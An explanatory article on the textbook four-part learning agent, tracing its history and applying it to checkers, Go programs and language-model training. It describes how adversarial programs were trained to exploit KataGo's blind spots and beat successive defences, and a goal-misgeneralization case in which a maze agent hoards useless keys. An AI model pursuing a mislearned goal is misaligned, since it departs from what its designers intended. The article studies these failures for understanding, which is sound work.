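# The four-part learning agent and how each part can fail

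## The learning agent and its four parts

A learning agent is a system that perceives its surroundings, acts on them, and uses the results of past actions to act better later. Examples include a checkers program that improves by playing games and a language model during the stage of training when scores on its answers change how it answers next time. Artificial intelligence textbooks divide a learning agent into four parts. The performance element chooses actions, the critic judges the results against a standard of good performance, the learning element uses those judgments to change the performance element, and the problem generator proposes actions that will teach the system something.

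This version of the scheme comes from the chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, though its main ideas are older. The four parts are roles, so one program may fill two of them and people may fill another. The division helps most when something goes wrong, because a fault in each part needs a different repair. An agent that still plays badly after long training may have a poor critic, a poor learning element, inadequate practice, or a performance element too simple to represent what it needs to learn.

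### The basic terms

An agent is anything that one can regard as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A robot senses with cameras and acts with motors. A program receives keystrokes, files and network packets, and acts by displaying text, writing files or sending packets. An agent need not be intelligent or have a purpose. Russell and Norvig point out that one could even describe a pocket calculator as an agent that displays "4" on receiving "2 + 2 =", although this description would not help anyone understand calculators.

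A percept is what the sensors deliver at one instant, and an action is what the agent then does. The chapter's smallest example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. Each percept gives the cleaner's current square and whether that square is dirty. The cleaner can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. One complete rule for this world is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. A rule like this, which gives an action for every situation, is called a policy in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from scores on its behaviour.

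A performance measure is the designer's criterion for evaluating the effects of the agent's actions on the environment. For the vacuum cleaner, it might award one point for each clean square at each time step, over a thousand steps. By that measure, no other policy has a better expected score than the simple rule above. If the measure also subtracts a point for every movement, the same rule becomes a poor policy. Once both squares are clean, it keeps the cleaner moving back and forth for a net one point a step, while a cleaner that stopped would earn two. The measure comes from outside the agent. In *Intelligent Agents*, the first edition's version of the chapter, Russell and Norvig (1995) describe it as a standard that "we as outside observers" establish.

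Reward is a single number that measures how well a step or a whole episode went. Tesauro (1995), writing about a backgammon program that learned by playing against itself, describes a loop in which the agent observes a state, produces an action, and receives this number. Barto (1995) contrasts this with supervised learning, where the system learns from examples of correct behaviour. A reinforcement-learning agent gets a score for what it did but isn't shown the correct action.

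A value function is the agent's own learned estimate of the reward still to come from a given situation. Reward and value are easy to confuse, and a small example from an online tutorial, walkinglabs' *Training the Critic*, separates them. A corridor has three cells, S, M and G, and the episode ends at G. The policy moves right with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2. A step to the right earns −1. A step to the left earns −2 and leaves the agent in S. The expected total from each cell then has to satisfy two equations:

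V(M) = 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−2 + V(S))

V(S) = 0.8 × (−1 + V(M)) + 0.2 × (−2 + V(S))

The solution is −1.875 for M and −3.375 for S. Stepping right gives a reward of −1 in both cells, but S has a much lower value because the agent has further to go from there. An agent that learns a value function tries to estimate values like these from experience, without solving the equations.

The tutorial uses "critic" for the network that estimates these values, which is also the term's meaning in "actor-critic" methods of reinforcement learning. In the four-part scheme, the critic is instead the part that judges results against the performance standard.

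### What each part receives and passes on

Russell and Norvig's diagram puts the four parts inside a box, with the environment outside it. Percepts come in through the sensors and go to the performance element and the critic. The performance element turns percepts into actions, which leave through the actuators. The critic also receives a performance standard from outside the box. It uses the percepts and the standard to produce feedback, which it sends to the learning element.

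The performance element sends the learning element knowledge about how the agent currently chooses its actions, and the learning element sends back changes. The learning element also sends learning goals to the problem generator, which turns them into suggested actions for the performance element.

The diagram has no line from the critic to the performance element, so a bad verdict changes nothing until the learning element acts on it. It also has no line from the problem generator to the actuators. The problem generator can only make suggestions, and these must pass through the performance element, which chooses the actions.

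A performance element on its own is a complete agent, but it never improves. *Intelligent Agents* gives the sphex wasp as an example. The female drags a paralysed caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check it, and comes out to pull the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she returns to the dragging step and continues from there. She does this even after dozens of repetitions, because she can perceive and act but can't change her plan when it keeps failing.

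The agent needs a critic because its percepts don't indicate whether it is succeeding. Russell and Norvig give the example of a chess program that receives a percept showing that its opponent is in checkmate. The percept describes the board position but not whether that position is good, and a program meant to lose could receive the same one. Checkmate counts as a success only under a performance standard, which the critic applies. The textbook requires this standard to stay fixed and outside the agent, so that the agent cannot adjust it to fit its own behaviour.

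Their longer example is an automated taxi. The performance element is all the knowledge and procedures the taxi uses to select its driving actions. After the taxi makes a quick left turn across three lanes of traffic, the critic registers the shocking language of the other drivers. The learning element then forms a rule that the turn was a bad action and installs the rule in the performance element. The problem generator identifies areas of driving that need improvement and proposes experiments, such as trying the brakes on different road surfaces under different conditions. These experiments earn no fares, but they may lead to better driving.

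The taxi example also shows where reward comes from. Passengers leave no tip after a violent ride. On its own, a missing tip is just another percept, like the colour of a traffic light. The agent can learn that violent manoeuvres count against it only because the performance standard defines the missing tip as a loss. Russell and Norvig suggest understanding pain and hunger in animals the same way, as hardwired performance standards.

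Some learning doesn't require a verdict from the critic. When the taxi brakes at a certain pressure on a wet road, it can compare how much it slows down with how much it predicted it would, and correct its prediction. An agent with a broken or missing critic could learn a great deal this way about how the world works, including what its actions do, but it would have no basis for preferring one outcome to another.

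### One learning cycle in checkers

A standard teaching example supplies the arithmetic that the taxi story leaves out. Mitchell (1997), in *Machine Learning*, defines learning as improvement at some task, by some performance measure, through experience, and illustrates this with a program that learns checkers. According to *Mitchell ML Chapter 01*, a reader's notes on the book's first chapter, the task is to play checkers, the measure is the percentage of games won, and the experience is the program's practice against itself.

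The program does not learn moves directly. It learns a formula that gives every board a number, higher for better boards, and it plays the legal move that leads to the board with the highest number. Mitchell's formula has six features: each side's count of pieces, of kings, and of pieces under threat. Two are enough to follow the arithmetic:

V = w0 + w1 × own pieces + w2 × opposing pieces

If the weights start at 0, 5 and −5, each of the program's own pieces adds five points and each opposing piece subtracts five.

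The problem generator begins the cycle by setting the starting position. The simplest version always uses the normal opening board. A more ambitious one would construct positions that the program has rarely encountered.

Suppose the performance element then plays and reaches a board with four of its own pieces against three, which the formula values at 0 + 20 − 15 = 5. It captures a piece, the opponent captures nothing in reply, and the next board is four against two, which the formula values at 0 + 20 − 10 = 10.

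After the game, the critic goes through the record and produces training examples, each of which pairs a board with the value it should have. There is no record of the correct value for a mid-game board such as four against three, so the critic uses the value that the current formula gives to the board that came next. In the example for the four-against-three board, that value is 10.

The learning element compares the 10 with the formula's 5 and finds an error of 5. It changes each weight by the step size times the error times the feature that the weight multiplies, and it treats w0 as the weight of a feature that always equals 1. With a step size of 0.01 the changes are these:

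| Weight | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| w0 | 0 | 0.01 × 5 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.05 |
| w1 | 5 | 0.01 × 5 × 4 = 0.20 | 5.20 |
| w2 | −5 | 0.01 × 5 × 3 = 0.15 | −4.85 |

The first board is now worth 0.05 + 20.8 − 14.55 = 6.3, about a quarter of the way from 5 to 10. The performance element plays the next game with the new weights, and the cycle repeats.

The program corrects one guess using another, and the same change of weights moves both. The guess for the second board also rises, from 10 to 11.15, so the gap between the two guesses narrows only from 5 to 4.85.

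The end of the game keeps the process from being circular. A won board has a training value of 100, a drawn one 0 and a lost one −100, whatever the formula gives. Suppose that a game ends in a win with three pieces against none, and that the weights are still 0, 5 and −5. The formula values the final board at 15, so the error is 85. The weight on the program's own pieces rises by 0.01 × 85 × 3 = 2.55, over twelve times its change in the first example. The weight on opposing pieces doesn't change, because the error is multiplied by the number of opposing pieces, which is zero. Over many games, the values of finished boards spread back to earlier boards. *Mitchell ML Chapter 01* notes that borrowing values from later boards makes sense if the formula is more accurate late in the game than early on.

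In this design, the performance standard is used only to score finished games. Everything else the critic passes on comes from the agent's own formula. The performance element uses this formula to pick moves, and the critic uses it to make training values, so an error in it can affect both.

Even here, the critic's scores differ slightly from the measure the designer named. The percentage of games won treats a draw and a loss alike, but the critic scores a draw at 0 and a loss at −100. A program that learned these values well would tend to play for a safe draw from a bad position, even when a risky attempt to win would raise its winning percentage more. This hardly matters in checkers, and a designer could fix it by changing one number.

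### From Samuel's program to the textbook

The design also began with checkers, in the programs that Arthur Samuel described in 1959 and 1967, which are the earliest examples Russell and Norvig cite. In *A Model for Learning Systems* (1977), Smith, Mitchell and colleagues then tried to name the functions that any learning system has to perform. They listed six: performance element, instance selector, critic, learning element, blackboard and world model. *Models of Learning Systems* (1978), an encyclopedia article by Buchanan and colleagues, explains the less familiar ones. The instance selector picks the training cases. The blackboard is a shared store that the parts use to communicate, and the world model holds the fixed assumptions of the whole system, including the rules of the task and the standard that the critic applies. The article fits the scheme to a poker player, an industrial controller,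 a program that predicts the mass spectra of molecules, and a version of Samuel's program that learned from experts' recorded moves. In that version, the instance selector read board positions from a list, each with an expert's recommended move. The performance element ranked the plausible moves, the critic checked where the expert's move ranked and advised that it should come first, and the learning element adjusted the weights accordingly. A second layer chose which features of the board to weigh. Buchanan and colleagues insist that the components are "conceptual entities" and that a real system need not be physically divided in the same way.

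Mitchell, who had worked on the 1977 model, cut the list to four modules in his 1997 textbook. The performance system plays, the critic turns the record of play into training examples, the generalizer fits a formula to those examples, and the experiment generator sets the next problem. Russell and Norvig's four parts match these almost one for one, and they cite both the 1978 article and Mitchell's book for the general design. The first edition of their own textbook appeared in 1995, so the influence may have run both ways. Their version drops the blackboard and keeps only the performance standard from the world model, as a separate item outside the agent. The scheme was ordinary course material by 2004, when a slide from an MIT artificial intelligence class, *A General Model of Learning Agents* (2004), gave the four parts and the performance standard one line each.

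Some of the renamed parts also work differently. An instance selector picks training cases, which a human trainer supplies in many of the 1978 examples. A problem generator has the more active job of suggesting actions for the agent to try in the world. Mitchell's critic passes on board positions with target values attached, while Russell and Norvig's passes on feedback about how well the agent is doing. Their definition is looser and covers more systems.

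### The same parts in the training of a language model

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It is first trained to predict existing text. Developers then often train it further with reinforcement learning. They give the model a prompt, sample several answers, score each one, and adjust the network to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The four parts fit this loop fairly well, as the right-hand column below shows. That column is an interpretation, since the older designs weren't made with systems like these in mind.

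| Textbook | Model of 1977–78 | Mitchell's modules | Reinforcement learning of a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance element | Performance element | Performance system | The model, with the procedure that samples its answers |
| Critic | Critic | Critic | A grader, a set of tests or a reward model |
| Learning element | Learning element | Generalizer | The training algorithm |
| Problem generator | Instance selector | Experiment generator | The choice of prompts and the sampling of varied answers |
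| Performance standard | Part of the world model | Values of finished games | What the developers decide to count as a good answer |

In one round on a mathematics problem, the developers' software might draw the problem from a collection, and the model might produce eight different answers. Choosing the problem and producing several answers are both functions of the problem generator, because they determine what the model practises on and provide alternatives to compare. The performance element writes each answer. The critic is a checking program that compares each final result with the known solution and gives 1 to the two right answers and 0 to the six wrong ones.

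In one common arrangement, the training algorithm then subtracts the average score, here 0.25, from each of the eight scores. This gives +0.75 for the right answers and −0.25 for the wrong ones, and the algorithm changes the network's weights to make the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less. If all eight answers had been wrong, every difference would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the round, however good the critic and the algorithm were. Whether the problem was too hard or the answers were too similar, the failure would have been in the problem generator.

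Many tasks, such as writing a tactful letter, have no program that can check the result. For these, developers often use a reward model as the critic. A reward model is a second network trained on people's judgements to predict which answers people would prefer. Because it is learned, it can be wrong in ways that a comparison with a known solution cannot.

The four-part description fits language models loosely in some places. The textbook's taxi carries all four parts and keeps learning on the road. Developers usually release a language model without three of them, so the public uses a performance element with fixed weights. The 1978 article allowed for this, noting that a performance element can generally run without the rest of the system and that some systems keep training sharply separate from later use. When a user corrects a released model and the next reply is better, the correction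 has become part of the text the model is reading, and so part of its percepts. The weights have not changed, and the improvement ends with the conversation unless the developers later train on the correction or the software stores it and supplies it again. Strictly, the learning agent is the whole training arrangement, of which the model is one part.

A second difference is in the information each part receives. In the textbook's diagram, the critic receives the same percepts as the performance element, whereas a grader of mathematics answers usually has the solution, which the model lacks. The training algorithm uses the grader's score to change the model, but the score ordinarily never appears in the text the model reads, so the reward is not one of the model's percepts.

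People also do more of the work than the diagram suggests. They write or select many of the prompts and supply the judgements used to train reward models. *Models of Learning Systems* describes a similar arrangement in MYCIN/TEIRESIAS, a program in which a human expert did the critic's whole job, from judging the results to suggesting which rules to alter. The article calls such learning semiautomated. Developers also sometimes use one language model to grade another's answers, or a model to grade its own, in which case a single network serves as performance element in one step and as critic in the next. The two roles remain distinct, and a model that writes good answers may still be a poor judge of them.

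## The performance element, which chooses the actions

The performance element takes in percepts and decides on actions. Russell and Norvig treat it as the whole agent for most of their chapter on agents. They describe agents that respond directly to what they perceive, then agents that keep a model of the world, pursue goals or weigh up outcomes. They discuss how such programs are created only at the end. In a learning agent, any of these designs can serve as the performance element, and the learning element can change any piece of knowledge inside it.

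The performance element is separate from the performance standard, which the critic applies, though the two are easy to confuse. If a chess program's designers reversed the standard so that losing counted as success, the program would still play its next game as before. Its moves would change only after the learning element had acted on the critic's new feedback.

The performance element keeps working when learning is switched off, as in a released language model. Another example is a pattern classifier in *Models of Learning Systems*, whose trainer adjusts the weights on examples of known class and then holds them constant. The performance element can also include more than the learned weights. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman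 Go AIs* that the network alone plays about as well as a top-100 European player. With the same weights and 4,096 "visits" (steps in building the tree of continuations) per move, they rate KataGo much stronger than the best humans.

### What it can represent

Russell and Norvig advise designers to decide what kind of performance element the finished skill will need before asking how the agent will learn it, because the agent can only learn behaviours that the performance element can express.

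The two-feature checkers formula from the previous section shows the limit because it counts only each side's pieces. Suppose the program has four pieces against three on each of two boards. No pieces are threatened on the first board, but two of the program's pieces are about to be captured on the second. With weights of 0, 5 and −5, the formula scores both boards at 5. Other weights could change the score, but it would still be the same for both boards, so the program could not learn to distinguish them even with a perfect critic and unlimited practice. Mitchell's full formula can distinguish them because it also counts threatened pieces.

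Samuel's checkers program went further because its upper layer could replace useless features, but only with features from a list that Samuel had drawn up. *Models of Learning Systems* makes the general point that a system with a single layer of learning can never move outside its own fixed assumptions.

A more expressive representation can describe more situations, but it makes reasoning and learning harder, so the most expressive form isn't always the best choice. *Intelligent Agents* gives the example of a truck reversing into a dairy farm while a loose cow blocks its path. A driving program that describes the world by a fixed list of attributes is unlikely to have one for this situation, but a program that represents objects and the relations between them could describe it.

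### Missing and unfamiliar inputs

A performance element with enough expressive power can still choose badly when it lacks information, even if the critic scores it correctly and the learning element works correctly. For example, a pedestrian who steps into a busy road without looking has no percept of the approaching truck. Russell and Norvig don't excuse the pedestrian for this, because looking was an available action and a rational agent would have looked first.

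The performance element sometimes fails to extract information that is present in its input. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, trained a small language model, Gemma2 2B, to play tic-tac-toe, scoring 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Against an opponent that moved at random, training raised the model's average score from 0.15 to 0.75 when each prompt listed the legal moves. Without the list, the trained model reached only 0.45. The list added no information, since a legal move is any empty square and the prompt already showed the board.

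Inputs unlike anything in training cause a different kind of trouble. The dung beetle in *Intelligent Agents* plugs its nest with a ball of dung. If someone takes the ball away en route, the beetle carries on and goes through the motions of plugging the nest with nothing. Evolution built in the assumption that the ball would still be there. Trained networks carry assumptions too, with the added difficulty that nobody wrote them down. (An agent can also stay competent in new conditions while pursuing the wrong goal. This is goal misgeneralization, which the section on the learning element covers.)

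### When search selects errors

Many performance elements estimate what each available action is worth and take the one with the highest estimate. This can go wrong even when every estimate is correct on average.

Suppose that ten actions are all truly worth 0, and that the agent estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. The chance that one estimate falls below a number x is Φ(x), the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that all ten do is Φ(x) multiplied by itself ten times. The average of the largest estimate follows from this, with φ standing for the bell curve itself:

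E[largest of 10] = ∫ x · 10 · φ(x) · Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54

The best-looking of the ten actions appears to be worth about 1.54 on average, although its true value is 0. The agent avoids overestimating its choice only if all ten errors are negative, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. The overestimate averages about 2.51 with a hundred actions and about 3.24 with a thousand. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse.

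The mistake does no harm in this example, because the actions are equally good. But suppose there is also an eleventh action with a true value of 1, and the agent knows that value exactly. The agent takes it only when the other ten estimates all fall below 1, which has a probability of 0.841¹⁰, or about 18%. On average the agent gets 0.18 when it could have got 1, while its estimate for the action it chooses averages more than 1.54. With a hundred worthless alternatives instead of ten, it would choose the good action about three times in a hundred million. The agent does worse with more options because its estimates have not become more accurate.

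A second, independent estimate of the chosen action would average 0 and expose the error. Looking further ahead in a game can help in a similar way, because it replaces a guess about the present position with better-informed guesses about later ones. But this depends on the errors being independent. If one misconception distorts the estimate of every position the search reaches, a longer search will mostly confirm it.

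### The attacks on KataGo

Go is a good place to look for such misconceptions because the rules determine who has won, so the critic has little room for error. KataGo's network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Its search relies on both.

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights, and its search used that network to predict KataGo's replies. In effect, the training searched for positions that KataGo misjudged.

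The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack on the patched version. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured it. The adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo used no search and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. With the passing rule removed, it won 97.3% at the same setting. More search helped KataGo, but slowly. The adversary still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, a setting that takes over an hour per move on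 high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary played Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo because KataGo's network misjudged the rings. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. That pattern fits a shared error better than the independent errors assumed in the calculation above.

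People could use the trick too. One member of the team, an expert player, learned it from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. KataGo's weights did not change between games, so it could not learn from these defeats, and an opponent could repeat the trick indefinitely.

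### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where a ring attack was under way. By May 2023 a new KataGo network using only 32 visits beat the original adversary in all 50 games. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games against that network at 4,096 visits.

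In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested two other defences and a version of this one with more than twice as much of the special practice. They trained new attackers against each defence.

| Defence | Attack | Visits per move for the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions, December 2023 network | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
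| Practice from attack positions, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | Ring, final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| A different type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gave up two stones to set up a recapture that the rule against repeating a position then forbade. The alternating scheme did better in one respect, because its final program usually beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. The separately trained attacker, which had used less than 5% of the defender's training compute, also won only 4% of games once the defender had 4,096 visits. But the final attacker of the series, which had used 26%, kept winning at much higher visit counts.

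KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its reading of the board from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. The fault would then be in what the performance element tends to represent. Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by training a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which lacks that local bias. The program lost to the same kind of attack. They now suspect that the cause is practice against oneself, since an opponent with the same blind spot can't exploit it. If they are right, the failure appears in the performance element but originates in the choice of practice, which is the problem generator's job.

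These tests end with the network of May 2024, so they don't show how KataGo's networks of 2025 and 2026 would fare. Even if those networks did well against known attacks, they might lose to a new one, as the earlier defences did once someone trained a new attacker. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and they think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully. The obstacle is the compute needed to find the attacks, which in their alternating scheme was 18 times what the defence needed.

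### Knowing and doing in language models

KataGo lost because its estimates were wrong. A language model can write down the right estimates and then choose against them. Schmied and colleagues measured this with a set of buttons, each of which pays a random amount around its own fixed average. The player has 50 presses and tries to collect as much as possible. A standard method, the upper confidence bound or UCB, gives every button a score and presses the one with the highest:

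score = average payout so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of presses so far in the game and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for buttons that the player has rarely pressed. An untried button has n = 0 and an infinite score, so the method tries every button once before comparing averages.

The researchers instructed Gemma2 27B, the largest model in their study, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them in 64 parallel games. They counted a calculation as correct if it gave the right button the highest score, even when the figures were slightly off. By that test, 87% were correct (an appendix gives 89%). Among these, the model pressed the right button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases, it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. The paper's introduction gives 64% for this last figure,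 but the gap between calculating and acting is large either way.

The paper reproduces a reply in which the model makes this slip. The model gives the green button a score of about 1.47, blue about 1.17, and the untried buttons infinity, noting that it will explore those later. It then names green as the button with the highest score and presses it. "Knowing" in this experiment therefore means having written the right figures. In this reply, the model makes its error when it picks out the highest figure, before it acts, so some of the gap may be faulty reasoning rather than a failure to act on a settled conclusion.

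Schmied and colleagues also trained the 2B and 9B versions with reinforcement learning for 30,000 updates. The reward was the buttons' payouts, with a penalty of 5 for any answer that contained no valid choice. Both models improved, and their totals came closer to what always pressing the best button would have earned. The 2B model also became less likely to copy whichever button appeared most often in its record, even when the record showed a better one. When the record contained few repetitions, these copied choices fell from 70% to 35%, but the model still tended to copy after long runs of repetition.

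The paper concludes that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. Its evidence is indirect, because the researchers measured the gap in the 27B model but trained the smaller ones. They expected their findings to carry over to larger models but did not test any, and a 27B model from 2024 is a weak guide to the leading systems of 2026.

When the researchers trained the model on 32,000 recorded games played by UCB, it came close to UCB's own results, whether or not the records included the written calculations. A network of this kind can therefore represent a good policy for the task. Training on payouts alone had not produced one, partly because the models tried too few buttons, which the section on the problem generator discusses. Doubling the length limit on each answer from 256 to 512 tokens during training also raised the 2B model to the level of the trained 9B model, while a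 limit of 16 or 64 tokens left it too little space to work out a choice.

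## The learning element, which turns feedback into change

The learning element uses the critic's feedback to change the performance element. It has to determine what to change and by how much, and the feedback alone is seldom enough to do so. A Go program may lose after making more than a hundred moves, each computed from millions of network weights, and the result doesn't show which moves or weights caused the loss.

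*Models of Learning Systems* acknowledges that the line between critic and learning element isn't sharp. A critic may only evaluate, or it may also locate the mistake and recommend a repair. The article adopts the convention that the critic decides what kind of change the system needs, and the learning element works out how to make that change in the rules or parameters. In most reinforcement learning, the critic passes on only a number, so the learning element has to work out both what to change and how.

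### Credit assignment in LEX

Credit assignment means working out which of many decisions caused a good or bad result. LEX, a program that Mitchell and his colleagues built around 1980 to learn symbolic integration, is a small example of this problem. It applied rules such as integration by parts one at a time until no integral remained. It could recognise a finished solution, but nothing marked the individual steps as good or bad.

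A successful solution can contain bad steps. For example, a solver can integrate x cos x by parts in two ways. If it chooses u = x and dv = cos x dx, it gets x sin x − ∫ sin x dx, which takes one more rule to solve. If it chooses u = cos x and dv = x dx, it gets ½x² cos x + ½∫ x² sin x dx, which is harder than the original integral. The solver can still reach the answer after the second choice by working back to the original integral.

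*The Role of the Critic in Learning Systems* (Dietterich and Buchanan, 1981) describes how LEX decided which steps deserved credit. A step earned credit if it led to a solution less than 1.15 times as long as the best one known from that point. If the best known solution took ten steps, a step that led to an eleven-step solution earned credit, but one that led to a twelve-step solution did not. LEX then generalised from the credited steps to learn when each rule was worth applying.

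The margin allows for near-ties. LEX compared a step only with the best known solution, so it could credit a wasteful step if its search had missed a shorter route. In LEX, a module called the critic assigned this credit. When the critic supplies only a score, the learning element's update rule assigns credit statistically over many attempts.

### Two update rules

Temporal-difference learning adjusts the agent's value function. After each step it applies this rule:

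V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the situation before the step, s′ the situation after it, r the reward and α the step size. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error, which measures how much better or worse the step turned out than the agent had estimated. The checkers program used an early update rule similar to this one.

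The three-cell corridor from the first section shows how the error assigns credit. With no discount, the correct values are −3.375 for S and −1.875 for M. A step right from S gives an error of −1 − 1.875 + 3.375 = +0.5, and a step left gives −2 − 3.375 + 3.375 = −2. The rule credits the step right and penalizes the step left immediately, rather than at the end of the episode. Because the policy goes right 80% of the time, the errors average 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 2 = 0, so the correct estimate doesn't change on average.

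Policy-gradient methods change the policy directly:

θ ← θ + α (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

θ stands for the network's weights, π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and R for the total reward. The baseline b is often an average reward. The gradient term, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction to move the weights to make the action more probable. When R − b is negative, the weights move in the opposite direction, which makes the action less probable.

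In the mathematics example from the first section, R − b was +0.75 for each right answer. A simple version of the rule applies that number to every token in the answer. Even if the answer contains one decisive idea, a page of routine algebra and a mistake that later cancelled out, all of them become more likely. The method relies on repetition to sort them out. The decisive idea should turn up more often in right answers than in wrong ones, while the effects on irrelevant tokens roughly cancel over many rounds. Actor-critic methods combine the two rules by replacing R − b with a number built from temporal-difference errors, which gives each decision its own score.

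### Credit for the wrong decision

The learning element can credit a step because it usually comes before success, even if the step helps only under certain conditions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, while picking up a key earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so almost any key was worth fetching.

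The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. The credit for fetching keys had been accurate in training, but the training never taught the agent that keys stop being useful once all the chests are open.

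### Changing too much on one verdict

*Models of Learning Systems* describes a trade-off in how much a system should change in response to a single piece of feedback. Some learning elements adopt exactly what the critic supplies. The article's example is Patrick Winston's program, which learned descriptions of block structures such as arches from examples it treated as correctly labelled. This approach is fast when the critic is reliable, but one wrong piece of feedback can commit the system to an assumption from which it cannot recover. Smaller changes make the system less vulnerable to such errors but require more training examples. A third approach is to weigh several examples together, as Meta-DENDRAL did when it derived rules of chemistry from noisy laboratory measurements.

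Suppose an action always works, but the critic wrongly reports failure one time in ten, at random. The learner scores success as 1 and failure as 0, and moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards each report. With α = 1, the estimate always equals the latest report, so one false report drops it from 1 to 0. If the agent then avoids the action, it receives no further reports about it and can't correct the mistake. With α = 0.1, a false report moves the estimate only from 0.9 to 0.81, but the learner needs 22 reports to cover 90% of the distance from its starting estimate to the right one.

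Modern algorithms often explicitly limit the size of each change. Langosco and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common actor-critic method, with a "clip range" of 0.2, which removes the incentive to push an action's probability more than about 20% above or below its old value in one round of updates. Such limits help against random errors, but if the critic errs in the same direction every time, they only delay the learner from reaching the same wrong estimate.

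### Estimates that grow without limit

An update rule can also fail with a perfect critic when the learner combines three common techniques. Function approximation uses one formula or network to supply the values for many situations, so changing one value changes others. Bootstrapping corrects an estimate towards another of the learner's own estimates, as the temporal-difference rule does with V(s′). Off-policy learning uses experience from a policy other than the one the agent is learning about. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* calls this combination the "deadly triad".

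A standard example needs only one weight, w. An episode has two situations in sequence and no rewards, so both have a true value of 0. The formula gives the first a value of w and the second a value of 2w. The weight starts at 1, the discount is 0.99, and the step size is 0.1. An update from the first situation then has a target of 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 and an error of 0.98, which raises w to 1.098. This also raises the value of the second situation, and with it the next target. After a hundred such updates, w is about 11,500.

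An agent learning from whole episodes would also update from the second situation, where the target is 0, and that update multiplies w by 0.6. Together, the two updates multiply w by 1.098 × 0.6, or about 0.66, so w shrinks towards the correct value. It grows without limit only if the data keep including the first step without the second, which can happen when a different policy gathered the data.

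Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, looked for this effect in networks that learned Atari games with all three techniques. In many runs, the estimates exceeded the largest total that the games' capped rewards allowed, although they did not grow without limit. Those runs tended to score worse. Such estimates were less common when the targets came from an older, only occasionally updated copy of the network. In practice, the triad often shows up as exaggerated values and poor play, which are harder to notice than a crash.

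### Forgetting and the loss of plasticity

A network uses the same weights for many tasks, and an update reduces the error only on the current examples. If the update spoils an older skill, nothing corrects the damage unless training still includes examples of that skill.

However, a fall in performance on an old task doesn't always mean that the network has lost the ability. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to separate worse performance from lost ability. They used one set of multiple-choice questions, each with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of it. They trained the model to answer as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the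 reverse.

Next, the researchers applied reinforcement learning to A questions only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B. The questions under both labels were the same, so the model could still answer them, but training had changed which of the two behaviours it used.

The policy-gradient rule explains the shift. The paper treats the model as a mixture in which behaviour i has weight wᵢ and earns an average reward rᵢ on the training questions. The average reward of the whole mixture is J = Σ wᵢrᵢ. If ηᵢ is the adjustable score that determines each weight, the gradient is:

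∂J/∂ηᵢ = wᵢ (rᵢ − J)

Suppose that Alice earns 0.6 on A questions and Bob earns 0, with equal weights. Then J is 0.3, Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Results on B questions are not in the formula, so Alice is not penalised for refusing them. Because of the factor wᵢ, a behaviour with almost no weight barely changes. In this idealised model, later training on B would have to raise Bob's weight from almost zero.

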